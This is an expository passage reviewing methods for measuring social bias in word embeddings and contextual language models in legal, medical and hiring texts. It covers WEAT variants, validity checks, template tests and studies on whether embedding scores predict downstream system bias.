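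A baseline model without any word list explained 1.7% of the variation in share prices around the calls. Adding the words that only the experts had listed raised this to 2.1%, while adding those that only the algorithm had picked raised it to 4.6%. The 48 words on both lists raised it the most, to 5.4%, so agreement between two independent methods is a good reason to trust a word. García and colleagues also found that the algorithm's words worked better than the experts' on annual reports and newspaper articles, which the algorithm had not been trained on, so a learned list can carry over to other kinds of text.

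However, learning the words from outcomes can make a bias test circular. If people from one group lose more of their cases, the algorithm will pick words typical of those cases as signs of failure. The test will then find the group's names close to the words for failure because of how the list was made. In the Swiss results, the words that went with dismissal included "victime", and those that went with success included "Hausfrau" and "Behinderte" (disabled people). None of these words means winning or losing. An analyst who wants to learn words from court outcomes should at least compare cases of the same type and remove any words that describe people.

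Lists of tone words are still needed alongside outcome words. *Measuring Judicial Sentiment*, a study of US appellate opinions, used the random assignment of judges to estimate the effects of the sentiment they express. More positive sentiment made a later reversal more likely and increased the number of citations. How judges write about people can therefore affect later cases, regardless of who won the original one.

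### Asking the people affected

All these methods leave the choice of subject to researchers. In the European project BIAS, which studies recruitment, people who hire, apply for jobs or campaign against discrimination helped make that choice. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* (Kurpicz-Briki, Ikae and colleagues, 2026) describes seven workshops in seven countries with 144 participants, including personnel managers, workers, members of campaign groups and AI specialists. Each group received an invented job applicant and wrote that person's cover letter. The participants then marked the words that might prejudice an employer for or against the applicant and rewrote those passages.

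The workshops produced 389 words and sentences. Participants classed 181 as causing positive bias, 182 as causing negative bias and 26 as dependent on context. They disagreed about 59, which is useful to know because a word that people in the field can't agree on is a poor choice for a list that should have a clear tone.

The researchers had to make further decisions to turn these notes into a test. In Iceland, participants mentioned the stereotype of the "Asian technology nerd", so the researchers used Icelandic and Chinese surnames to represent the two groups and compared them on words for technology and leisure. For a Swiss test on age and productivity, they first included *Karriereorientierung* (career orientation) among the productive words. They replaced it with *Effizienz* (efficiency) after realising that people naturally associate careers with youth, so the original word would have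 built the expected answer into the test.

Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues ran the new tests on general-purpose word vectors (one fixed vector per word), alongside tests from earlier research, most of them translated. The table shows the number of significant results, counting each version of a test separately.

| Language | Workshop tests | Earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| German | 4 of 5 | 5 of 7 |
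| Dutch | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Norwegian | 7 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| Icelandic | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
| Turkish | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 17 of 30 | 17 of 31 |

Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues conclude that the translated tests often detect bias while several of the workshop tests give mixed results. In these vectors, though, the two kinds of test were significant about equally often. Those rates don't show which kind is better, because a non-significant result can be correct. For example, Turkish participants said that having many hobbies could count against an applicant, but the corresponding test was not significant. Employers may hold that view even if it doesn't appear in the general text used to train the vectors. The use of general text also limits what the workshops can show about specialised vocabularies, because the researchers ran no tests on vectors trained on job adverts or personnel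 files.

The results depend heavily on the exact words used. Two versions of a Norwegian test comparing Norwegian and Iranian names on positive and negative words gave d values of 0.36, which was not significant, and 1.57. Three Icelandic versions of the maths and arts test gave 0.02, 0.90 and 0.88. The Icelandic technology test gave 1.17 with surnames and −0.32 with country names. Each set of versions was meant to measure the same stereotype in the same vectors, so anyone who ran only one version would have reported a strong bias or none, depending on the version.

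Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues acknowledge that the invented applicants biased the workshops by steering the discussion. The Dutch tests deal with disability because one applicant in the Dutch workshop had a disability. Organisers of a similar workshop on court opinions, with former litigants and lawyers, would have to choose the sample cases just as carefully, since participants shown only criminal appeals would be unlikely to suggest words for a custody dispute.

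## Checking whether the adapted test is right

A test that uses words chosen for a field can still measure the wrong thing. Matthews and colleagues used everyday pleasant and unpleasant words in their control tests on flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so those tests can't show whether the legal word lists work. They report no control test for those lists, but they printed them in full, so readers can look for faults before trusting the scores.

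### Faults in the legal lists

The 96 positive legal words mostly describe people and their manners, such as "amiable", "punctual" and "thrifty". The 100 negative words mostly describe arguments, evidence and rulings, such as "meritless", "inadmissible" and "untimely". The lists therefore differ in subject as well as tone, so a name's score depends partly on whether judges discuss the person or the person's arguments.

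The mismatch may come from the subtraction that produced the lists, which favours positive words that lie far from the negative seeds. "Correct" was a positive seed, but judges use it in similar sentences to "wrong" and "mistaken", so it probably lies too close to those words to rank high. "Amiable" has little to do with legal reasoning and probably lies far from all the negative seeds. Only two of the ten positive seeds, "faithful" and "intelligent", appear in the final positive list, while all ten negative seeds appear in the negative one.

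The mismatch would cancel out in WEAT if it affected every name equally, but it may affect some groups more than others. Suppose judges treat two groups equally well. One group appears mostly in disputes over wills and jobs, where opinions describe people's characters. The other appears mostly in asylum appeals, where opinions go through the applicant's arguments. The first group's names might have an average cosine of 0.12 with the positive words and 0.10 with the negative ones, while the second group's names might have averages of 0.08 and 0.14. Their associations would be +0.02 and −0.06, and the test would report a bias against the second group.

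This could be why Asian and Pacific Islander surnames did well on everyday pleasantness and badly on legal tone. Matthews and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so it is only an inference from the lists. They did repeat their tests within seven areas of law, including crimes, property and contracts, where the cases should be more alike. With the gender terms, they found a clear difference on motions in every area except crimes, so the mix of areas can't fully explain that result. An analyst could check the tone lists by splitting them into two tests, one comparing words like "courteous" and "rude" and the other comparing words like "persuasive" and "meritless".

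Some of the negative words can also describe good news for a party. When an appeal court calls a ruling against Ms Chen "erroneous", "arbitrary" or "unconstitutional", she has probably won. The negative list also includes "merit" and "justified", perhaps because judges so often write "without merit" and "not justified". With "justify" and "justification", four words out of 100 are odd, but they matter much less than the mismatch between people and arguments.

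The outcome lists include all forms of "affirm" as good and all forms of "vacate" (to cancel a ruling) as bad, although a person who appeals a ruling wants it vacated, not affirmed. "Decline" also appears twice among the bad outcomes, so it counts double if the program used the list as printed. Rerunning the test without the eight forms of "affirm" and "vacate" would show how much they affect the result.

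Matthews and colleagues also expanded the lists for careers and families. Their family list has 29 female words, such as "aunt" and "stepmother", and 21 male ones. "Stepmother" is close to "she" because of what it means, so the extra female words would strengthen the measured association between women and family even in a corpus without stereotypes. "Girls" is on the family list and also among the female group words, so the test compares the word with itself. The original family list, with words like "home" and "parents", has neither problem and also gave a strong effect, so the conclusion about careers and families still holds. But "loving" is on both the family list and the positive legal list, so an association between women and family could slightly raise women's scores for tone.

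### How results change with the words

Other bias tests have similar faults. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 lists of words, which they call seeds, from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers re-used lists from earlier bias research, seven drew words from the corpus under study, and six borrowed them from the social sciences (some did more than one). Several lists contained the prejudice or the group they were meant to help measure. A list for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled", and a list for domestic work included "mom". Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list for one paper.

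To see how much the choice matters, they trained word2vec vectors on New York Times articles, Wikipedia articles and two sets of book reviews from Goodreads, repeating the training 20 times for each collection on random resamples of its documents. In one case study, they imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of romances or reviews of history and biography portray women more negatively. They took six lists of female words from earlier papers and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but widely varying results for history and biography, so the scholar could find a large difference between the genres or none, depending on the list.

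Part of that variation is unsurprising, because one of the six lists consists of stereotypically female jobs, such as "nanny" and "hairdresser", and a text can be rude about nannies without being rude about women. But all six lists came from published work on gender bias, and a researcher choosing quickly might have picked any of them.

Antoniak and Mimno also measured how well the vectors separate two word lists. They drew a line from one list's average vector to the other's, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and compared the two lists' average ranks. Scores range from 0, meaning no separation, to 1. The standard career and family lists scored 0.93. A pair of surname lists for Black and White Americans scored 0.05, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Bias tests can't measure much about two groups when the same names stand for both. The 90% rule for surnames in the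 court study avoids this problem.

A permutation test doesn't protect against a bad choice of words. As Antoniak and Mimno point out, it takes no account of words the researcher didn't select. A score can have a tiny p-value and still change sign if the researcher uses another reasonable word list. Antoniak and Mimno recommend tracing where each list came from, comparing it with alternatives and publishing it in full with the reasons for choosing it.

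*[Re] Badder Seeds* (van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study. The team wrote its own code because the original was not public, and asked one of the original authors for missing details. They confirmed that the results for women depend heavily on which list is used, and again found that the career and family lists separate well while some lists of names hardly separate at all.

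Antoniak and Mimno found that the more alike two word lists are, the less well a single direction in the vectors captures the difference between them. The correlation was −0.67 for randomly generated lists in Wikipedia, and they reported similar trends in the other corpora. When Van der Togt and colleagues repeated the analysis, they found the trend in Wikipedia and the New York Times, but in the Goodreads reviews it was almost absent or slightly reversed. They also couldn't reproduce the vocabulary sizes, counting 109,713 different words in the New York Times articles against 162,998 in the original. Neither discrepancy affects the main conclusion. However, the reproduction used the same corpora and word lists, so it confirms the calculations but doesn't show how far the problem extends to other fields.

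### Four checks from measurement theory

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or prejudice, and have developed standard checks for these measures. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2024) applied eight of these checks to bias in language technology. Four checks are especially useful for an adapted WEAT, including three of those eight.

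**Agreement with related measures.** If two tests measure the same bias, their results should correlate. Bommasani and Liang couldn't apply this check in its usual form because nobody had rigorously tested the earlier measures, and agreement with an unreliable measure proves little. Instead, they used a program to count words for men and women near eight occupations in Wikipedia, and its results correlated strongly with people's judgements of the same passages. Five researchers who judged 40 passages also agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). For court opinions, lawyers could read a sample of passages and judge how favourably each treats the person named.

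**Difference from unrelated measures.** A test of tone should not mainly measure how common a name is or how often it occurs in criminal cases. Psychologists call this requirement discriminant validity, and it is not among the eight. An analyst could calculate the association s for each of the 200 European surnames and correlate it with the number of opinions containing the name. A strong correlation within this single group would suggest that frequency also affects comparisons between groups. The analyst could also compare European surnames from the first and second halves of the alphabet. The effect should be close to zero, since judges have no reason to favour people in either half.

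**Stability under changed lists.** Bommasani and Liang report that their measures changed little when they altered the word lists. An analyst could test the legal lists by repeatedly drawing a random half of each, rerunning the test and counting how often the result changes sign. This would show whether the result depends on a few odd words, but it would miss a fault that runs through a whole list, because any random half of the positive legal words would still mostly describe people. The analyst therefore also needs a second list that someone else has built using a different method.

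One way to check an adapted test is to see whether its scores predict something that matters. Bommasani and Liang measured the gender lean of 104 occupations in word vectors for each decade of the twentieth century and compared the results with US employment figures from the same decades. They did the same with modern vectors and figures from 2010. Their own measure correlated significantly with employment in every case. Several earlier measures didn't, and one correlated strongly in the wrong direction, although all of them used the same word lists.

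Bommasani and Liang say the formula caused the wrong direction. To measure gender bias for "scientist", it in effect adds the cosine with "man" to the cosine with "woman", although bias lies in the difference between them. A test therefore needs a sound formula as well as a good word list, and the legal lists show that a sound formula isn't enough by itself.

For the court study, success in court would be a suitable outcome to predict. Court dockets record many rulings on motions, so an analyst could compare rare surnames whose bearers won most of their motions with rare surnames whose bearers lost most of theirs. If the winners' names were no closer to "granted" than the losers' names, the outcome test would not be measuring success in court.

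### Medical tests with known answers

Medicine offers better control tests than law does, because the answers are often on record. Prostate cancer affects men, ovarian cancer affects women, and meningitis affects the sexes about equally. Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, used such facts to build tests at the US Food and Drug Administration. They set up three comparisons of medical conditions using the words for men and women from one of the original WEAT lists:

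- Conditions at least 99 times as common in one sex, with six conditions for each sex.
- Conditions at least three times as common in one sex, with 11 for each sex.
- Conditions with a ratio of at most 1.25 to 1, in two lists of five.

A sound test on a well-informed model should find an association in the first two comparisons and none in the third. As another control, they combined the conditions from the 99:1 comparison with words for Black, Hispanic and White people. Since those conditions divide people by sex, the ethnic words should make little difference.

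They used SD-WEAT, a variant of WEAT that Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024) had introduced in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models* to avoid sorting the words into two fixed groups. SD-WEAT pools the male and female words, draws four at random, splits them into two pairs and calculates d. It does this 100 times and reports the standard deviation of the results. With eight words for each sex, about one draw in seven sets two male words against two female ones. If gender matters, these draws give large positive or negative values and increase the spread.

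Even tiny gaps can give a large d, so the spread doesn't fall to zero when gender is irrelevant, and the test needs a baseline. In the 2024 paper, Gray and colleagues ran 10,000 tests with random words from the vocabulary of the GloVe web vectors to measure the spread for words with no special connection to the comparison. A score is significant only if it is unusually high compared with the results for those random words.

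Gray and Wu tested the GloVe vectors and five newer language models. BERT and GPT-2 were trained on general text, LegalBERT on legal text, BioGPT on biomedical papers, and BioBERT on both general text and biomedical papers. The table gives each score with its p-value in brackets.

| Comparison | Should be significant | GloVe | BERT | LegalBERT | BioBERT | GPT-2 | BioGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
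| 99:1 or more | Yes | 0.900 (0.006) | 0.537 (0.188) | 0.400 (0.005) | 0.727 (0.003) | 0.449 (<0.001) | 0.912 (<0.001) |
| 3:1 or more | Yes | 0.833 (<0.001) | 0.555 (<0.001) | 0.200 (0.700) | 0.608 (<0.001) | 0.248 (0.359) | 0.596 (<0.001) |
| 1.25:1 or less | No | 0.553 (0.441) | 0.938 (0.113) | 0.749 (0.146) | 0.558 (0.956) | 0.588 (0.934) | 0.447 (0.012) |
| Ethnic control | No | 0.563 (0.888) | 0.700 (<0.001) | 0.302 (0.954) | 0.652 (0.339) | 0.394 (0.427) | 0.466 (0.999) |

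Nineteen of the 24 results are as expected. Only GloVe and BioBERT gave the expected results on all four tests. GloVe was trained on ordinary web pages and did as well as BioBERT, although Gray and Wu conclude that models trained on biomedical text capture these differences better than general ones do. BioGPT, which was trained only on biomedical papers, showed a gender association among the neutral conditions.

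Three further tests had less clear answers. Only GPT-2 had a significant score on side effects that one sex reports more often, which Gray and Wu attribute to noise. Only LegalBERT and BioBERT had significant scores on inherited diseases of Finns and Ashkenazi Jews, and on conditions whose frequency differs between Black, Hispanic and White Americans.

BERT's result on the ethnic control shows that a failure can be hard to interpret. Gray and Wu suggest that BERT may not have understood the words. But a control is meant to reveal faults in the test, so the test could equally be at fault. Ordinary WEAT, run on each pair of ethnic groups, found no significant association in BERT. The control also isn't perfectly neutral, since prostate cancer is more common in Black men than in White men in the United States.

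SD-WEAT also can't show the direction of a bias, which is a serious limitation. A standard deviation has no sign, so a model that linked prostate cancer with women would get the same score as one that linked it with men. Gray and Wu partly made up for this in a separate experiment on BioBERT. They added 16 irrelevant words, such as "rock" and "bicycle", to the pool and calculated the average effect of each word. "Woman", "she" and "her" had the strongest links with the female conditions, as they should, while "book" stood out for the neutral conditions.

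SD-WEAT can miss associations that WEAT finds. In the 2024 paper, scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.79 across the ten original WEAT tests on GloVe vectors. But two gender tests, maths versus arts and science versus arts, were significant with WEAT and not with SD-WEAT (p above 0.99 and p = 0.28).

Gray and Wu also accepted only terms in GloVe's general web vocabulary. That made the models easier to compare, but it removed many rare diseases and left only five each for Finns and Ashkenazi Jews. The tests therefore cover only medical terms that also appear on ordinary web pages, and can't show how well SD-WEAT works on the most specialised ones. Anyone who copies the design for another field should take the terms from that field's own texts and accept that a general model may lack some of them.

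### Fact and prejudice

Some associations are factual, such as the one between ovarian cancer and women, so Gray and Wu leave it to health professionals to decide which associations they want a model to have. In their example of breast cancer, at least 99% of patients are women. A strong association with women is therefore accurate, but a hospital that worries about overlooking men with the disease might still prefer a weak one.

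One way to separate fact from prejudice is to state what an unbiased result would be. Bommasani and Liang define bias as the distance between the associations in a text or model and a chosen reference, such as equality, employment figures or the model's training data. Suppose 75% of patients with a condition are men, but only 60% of the patients described in a set of medical articles are. The articles over-represent men by 10 percentage points compared with an equal split, but under-represent them by 15 points compared with the actual patients. Both statements are correct, so readers need to know which reference a report of bias uses.

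This works well for counts of people in a text but less well for cosines, because a cosine of 0.3 with "men" and 0.1 with "women" doesn't mean that men get 75% of the mentions. With vectors, comparing groups of conditions, as Gray and Wu did, is safer. A strong gender association among conditions that affect both sexes equally can't simply reflect who gets ill.

A model can also add its own bias to the facts in a corpus. Dutta and colleagues separated the two in their study of Indian divorce proceedings. They used a language model to judge how often sentences describe a man mistreating a woman and how often the reverse, and took the difference. They then swapped all the gendered words, so that "the wife tortured the husband" became "the husband tortured the wife", and ran the model again. A neutral model should give the same difference with the opposite sign.

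For example, if the difference is 0.5 in the original sentences and −0.3 after the swap, the part from the corpus has changed sign, while the part from the model's own lean towards seeing men as perpetrators has stayed the same. The corpus contributes 0.4 and the model 0.1, since 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. This estimate is useful, but it assumes that the two parts simply add up.

Dutta and colleagues had good reason to suspect the model of bias. When they had BERT fill the gap in sentences about one person guiding another, it gave "man" a probability of 0.71 as the guide of a woman, but "woman" only 0.36 as the guide of a man. Without the swap, a reader could mistake a bias like this for a fact about the divorce records.

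The same distinction applies to motions in US courts. If men in the corpus won a larger share of their motions than women did, an association between male names and "granted" would reflect that fact. Word vectors can't show whether the judges decided those motions fairly.

### Whether the scores predict what a system does

Even a well-validated embedding test may be of little use to a developer, who needs to know how the finished system treats people. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT scores predict this. They trained vectors, measured their bias with WEAT, built a system on them and measured how much better the system worked for one group than for another. They then altered the vectors to make them more or less biased and repeated the measurements, comparing hundreds of models.

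The two downstream tasks were detecting hate speech on Twitter, in English and Spanish, and coreference, in which a program works out which person a pronoun refers to. The coreference test sentences come in pairs, such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and the same sentence with "she". A biased program links the pronoun to the physician more often when it is "he".

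Higher WEAT scores did not consistently go with larger gaps in performance, as they would if WEAT predicted bias in these systems. For coreference, there was a moderate positive correlation with word2vec vectors but no positive correlation with FastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship, partly because higher scores went with a larger gap in the share of hate speech detected when the researchers altered the finished vectors, but with a smaller gap when they altered the training text. None of the Spanish gender tests showed a positive correlation.

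These results make a strong case for abandoning embedding tests. A developer who screens vectors with WEAT may reject harmless ones and release harmful ones. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues accept that some combination of word lists, algorithm and task might give reliable predictions. But to find that combination, the developer would have to measure the system's behaviour, and could then use those measurements instead.

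The main reply is that the study often compared different biases. Katô and Miyao point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) that one WEAT test concerned maths and arts, while the coreference sentences concerned occupations. They repeated the experiment with word lists taken from the downstream tests, using 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. The table shows the range of correlations between WEAT and the system's performance gap, across both algorithms and several performance measures.

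| Downstream task | Words from the task's own test | Original WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, matching the words turned a useless score into a good predictor. For hate speech it made little difference, and only one of the 12 correlations with matched words was significant. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference depends directly on the link between an occupation and a pronoun, which is also what WEAT measures. But a tweet isn't hate speech just because it contains a hateful word.

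The coreference result is weaker evidence for matched lists than it looks. Katô and Miyao also changed the words they used to make the vectors more or less biased. In the matched condition, they shifted the same occupation words that appear in the coreference sentences, so both measurements were bound to change. With the original lists, they shifted words for careers, maths, science and the arts, which have less to do with those sentences. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better measurement. It also compares artificially altered vectors, and a developer choosing between two unaltered sets might see a weaker relationship. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system still performed about 0.1 better on the stereotypical sentences (on a scale from 0 to 1).

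Studies of newer language models also give mixed results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models on a task that uses short biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias on that task, and another popular measure correlated less strongly, but five models are too few to be conclusive. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a measure of bias inside a model predicted the model's behaviour well when both were measured on the same dataset, but the relationship vanished (r² = 0.025) when the internal measurement used a different dataset. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) adds to the negative evidence, and its review of earlier work describes bias as "a family of context-dependent measurements".

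The evidence is therefore strong enough to rule out WEAT as a substitute for testing the system, but it doesn't rule out other uses. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human texts. A historian who wants to know how judges wrote about women has no downstream system to test, so needs the validity checks above more than a correlation with hate speech detection.

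Matthews and colleagues, who call for research on downstream effects, worry that a tool could miss successful motions by people from some groups. A developer could test for this by taking 1,000 sentences that report a successful motion, changing only the surname, and counting how often the tool recognises the success. If it recognises 95% with European surnames and 88% with Hispanic ones, the tool has a problem whatever its WEAT score. Embedding tests can then help the developer find the source.

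The developer could then check whether the surname vectors cause the gap by replacing each one with the average of all the surname vectors. This removes the differences between groups without changing anything else in the sentences. If the gap disappears, the surname vectors caused it, and each name's association with words like "granted" and "denied" may show which names to examine first. If the gap remains, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in how the tool recognises names.

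## Testing models that read words in context

A contextual model gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so it doesn't have to blend all the word's meanings into one vector. Much of the research on bias in such models concerns BERT, which Google released in 2018. Its developers hid words in a large body of text and trained it to predict them from the words on both sides. Its vector for "prejudice" in "dismissed with prejudice" can therefore differ from its vector in "racial prejudice", even if nobody has joined the words of the legal phrase into a single term beforehand.

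Whether a model interprets a field's terms correctly still depends on its training. Ratovicius and Tommasel conclude that models without legal training misread terms with a specific legal meaning, which makes false alarms about bias more likely. But extra training doesn't always help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a general model from the Llama 3.1 family with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. UltraMedical did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms.

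A model trained on one speciality's language can also misread another's. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), models trained to detect biased wording in obstetric notes often made errors on psychiatric ones. For example, "appropriately dressed" is a routine finding in a psychiatric examination, but elsewhere it could read as a comment on the patient.

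### Building a template test

In a contextual model, a word's vector depends on the sentence around it, so the tester has to supply a sentence. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), a 2019 adaptation of WEAT, uses templates such as "This is the ___". The tester puts each group word and each quality word into the templates, runs the sentences through the model, extracts one vector per sentence and applies the WEAT formula to the vectors.

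Researchers extract the vector in several ways. BERT adds a marker to the start of every sentence, and SEAT uses the marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Other researchers use the inserted word's vector, or average the vectors of all the pieces the model splits the text into.

Some template tests use the model's predictions instead of its vectors. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* gives the example of "___ is a doctor", where BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615. That figure alone doesn't show a bias about doctors, because BERT tends to prefer "he" whatever the occupation. The log probability bias score corrects for this by hiding the occupation too and comparing the results:

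score = ln [ P(he, occupation shown) / P(he, occupation hidden) ] − ln [ P(she, occupation shown) / P(she, occupation hidden) ]

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.20 when the occupation is hidden, and 0.45 and 0.30 when the occupation is "lawyer". The score, which corrects for the hidden-occupation probabilities, is ln 0.75 − ln 1.5, or −0.69. By this score, "lawyer" leans female, although the model still gives "he" the higher probability. Measuring what the model associates with lawyers requires this correction, but the uncorrected probabilities matter for software that will fill in the pronoun. Researchers have taken both views. A study of a Dutch model, with the same lead author as *Biased Rulers*, treated the general preference for male pronouns as the evidence of bias.

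### How far the choices agree

SEAT's templates are supposed to be neutral, so that the vector reflects only the inserted word. To check this, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* took professions stereotyped as male or female, drew 20 random subsets of ten from each group, and measured each subset's gender bias with different templates. If the templates were neutral, they would rank the subsets in nearly the same order.

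With SEAT's whole-sentence vectors, the correlations between supposedly neutral templates were often weak and sometimes negative. Even "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, had a very slight negative correlation. Results were steadier when the researchers used the inserted word's vector instead. The two extraction methods that used the sentence marker agreed least with the other methods, and only weakly with each other.

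This check is demanding because random subsets of the same professions may differ little in bias, so small quirks of a template can change their order. Two templates that rank the subsets differently might still give the same result for which of two very different models is more biased.

The researchers also measured how much BERT's predictions for the blank differed between each template and "This is the ___". They used relative entropy, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they diverge. They calculated it for the whole vocabulary and for gendered words only.

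| Template | All words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| That is the ___ | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| There is the ___ | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| The ___ is there | 1.15 | 0.14 |
| The ___ is a person | 2.35 | 0.17 |
| The ___ is a (second blank) | 2.57 | 0.83 |
| The ___ is an engineer | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills | 5.02 | 0.72 |

The last two templates, which are deliberately loaded, changed the predictions most overall. But for gendered words, the two-blank template, which is meant to be neutral, had a larger effect than the one about a nurse.

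Neutral templates are also a problem for specialised vocabularies because they remove the context that shows which meaning of a word applies. A contextual model can recognise "love" as a score in a report of a tennis match, but nothing in "This is love" points to that meaning. A tester who relies on such templates may therefore measure the everyday meaning, even when the model can distinguish the two in context. Using real sentences from the field avoids this, provided that the tester changes only the group word.

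### Crime words in legal models

Researchers can also write templates for a particular field. In *Measuring and mitigating gender bias in legal contextualized language models*, Bozdağ, Sevim and Koç of Bilkent University filled templates with crime words from an FBI database to measure gender bias in BERT models for legal work. They describe their study as the first to detect and reduce such bias in contextual models for law. Their approach resembles that of *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), which filled templates with professions and compared BERT's gender associations with US workforce statistics. The comparison showed that some associations reflected the actual workforce and others reflected stereotypes.

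Crime words suit a legal test because they keep their meaning in court documents, and researchers don't have to decide whether "burglary" counts as unpleasant. Templates such as "___ was convicted of robbery" and "___ was the victim of robbery" also separate offenders from victims, roles that were mixed up in the fixed vectors of the Indian divorce study.

As with the medical tests, the result should be compared with a baseline. Most people arrested in the United States are men, so comparing each crime's score with the share of men among those arrested for it would show which associations are stronger than the arrest figures alone would explain.

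To reduce the bias, Bozdağ and colleagues trained the legal models further on text from the European Court of Human Rights. They then ran the models on LexGLUE, a set of legal language tasks, to check that they still handled legal text well. Two of LexGLUE's seven tasks use cases from the same court, so the extra training could improve those results while harming others. The scores on the other five tasks are therefore better evidence of whether the training did any damage.

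They also propose deducting a penalty for bias from a model's performance score. This discourages developers from choosing a model on accuracy alone, but the combined score can hide how accurate and how biased each model is. A model that scores 80 with a penalty of 5 would tie with an unbiased model that scores 75, although a court might have good reason to prefer one of them.

### Illnesses in clinical notes

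Contextual models often get lower bias scores than fixed embeddings, but the scores may not be comparable. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, compared BioWordVec, a fixed embedding, with clinical-BERT, a contextual model. Both were trained partly on notes on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. For clinical-BERT, they put each term into a template for its category, such as "X is a type of personality traits".

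They measured bias by finding a direction in the vectors that separates male words from female ones, calculating each term's cosine with it, and averaging the absolute values of the cosines. The table gives these averages, and its last row shows the values expected from randomly oriented vectors for comparison.

| Category | Terms | BioWordVec | Clinical-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental disorders | 221 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
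| Sexually transmitted diseases | 15 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Personality traits | 639 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Random directions | – | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Sogancioglu and colleagues conclude that BioWordVec is more biased in all three categories, although the published averages for sexually transmitted diseases are equal. The last row raises a larger doubt. A random vector is rarely at an exact right angle to the gender direction, so its cosine, ignoring the sign, averages about

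√(2 / (πn))

for vectors of n numbers. BioWordVec has 200 numbers per vector and clinical-BERT has 768, which gives 0.056 and 0.029. The paper's overall averages are 0.06 and 0.03. The difference in length alone could therefore explain why the contextual model looks less biased. Real vectors don't point in random directions, so this is only a rough baseline. A better one would come from running the same calculation on ordinary words with no link to gender, as Gray and colleagues did for SD-WEAT.

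Sogancioglu and colleagues also compared the bias scores for individual conditions with the medical literature. They call a bias "accurate" if it matches the known difference between the sexes and "conflicting" if it doesn't. This comparison keeps the sign of each score, and they label positive scores as leaning female.

| Condition | Clinical-BERT | BioWordVec | More common in |
|---|---|---|---|
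| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.09 | 0.15 | Neither |
| Depression | −0.11 | −0.01 | Women |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.06 | 0.09 | Neither |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 0.10 | 0.19 | Men |
| Schizophrenia | 0.04 | 0.06 | Neither |

As labelled, both models have the wrong direction for depression and antisocial personality disorder, the two conditions with a known gender difference. If the labels were reversed, both models would be right about both conditions. This is possible because principal component analysis, the method used to find the gender direction, doesn't determine which end is female, so the analyst has to label it. The paper also describes depression as closer to men in one place and closer to women in another. It reports that breast cancer leans female, which supports the printed labels, but gives no score. Adding the score of a control with a clear answer, such as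 prostate cancer, to the same table would show whether the labels are right.

Testers could also compare a model's associations with the hospital's own records. Only 44% of the patients were women, and Sogancioglu and colleagues found that the men had more diagnoses of mental disorders. An association can therefore conflict with the medical literature and still describe the notes accurately. The researchers also warn that the literature isn't neutral, because doctors may underdiagnose a condition in one sex. A developer who wants a diagnostic tool to work for patients elsewhere should compare the associations with rates among those patients.

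### Job adverts and recommendations

A test can use complete documents instead of templates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, does this with assertive ("agentic") and cooperative ("communal") job adverts. It tests the job titles and the full descriptions separately on two current embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. The agentic adverts were closer to male terms in all four tests, with effect sizes (d) between 1.01 and 1.45.

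They represented each gender with eight words, such as "he" and "son", instead of one. They report that the large effects hold for these longer lists, which are less sensitive to one odd word.

The agreement with expectation is less surprising given that Kitahara and Yamaguchi drafted the adverts with an AI model and edited them to fit word lists that psychologists had already classified as masculine or feminine. The result is therefore most useful as a control test, showing that current embedding models register this known difference in language. It gives little information about how often real adverts contain that difference.

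They also had six small language models act as recruiters and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a man and to a woman with otherwise identical profiles. The average ratings were as follows.

| Candidate | Agentic adverts | Communal adverts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 | 0.82 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 | 0.26 |

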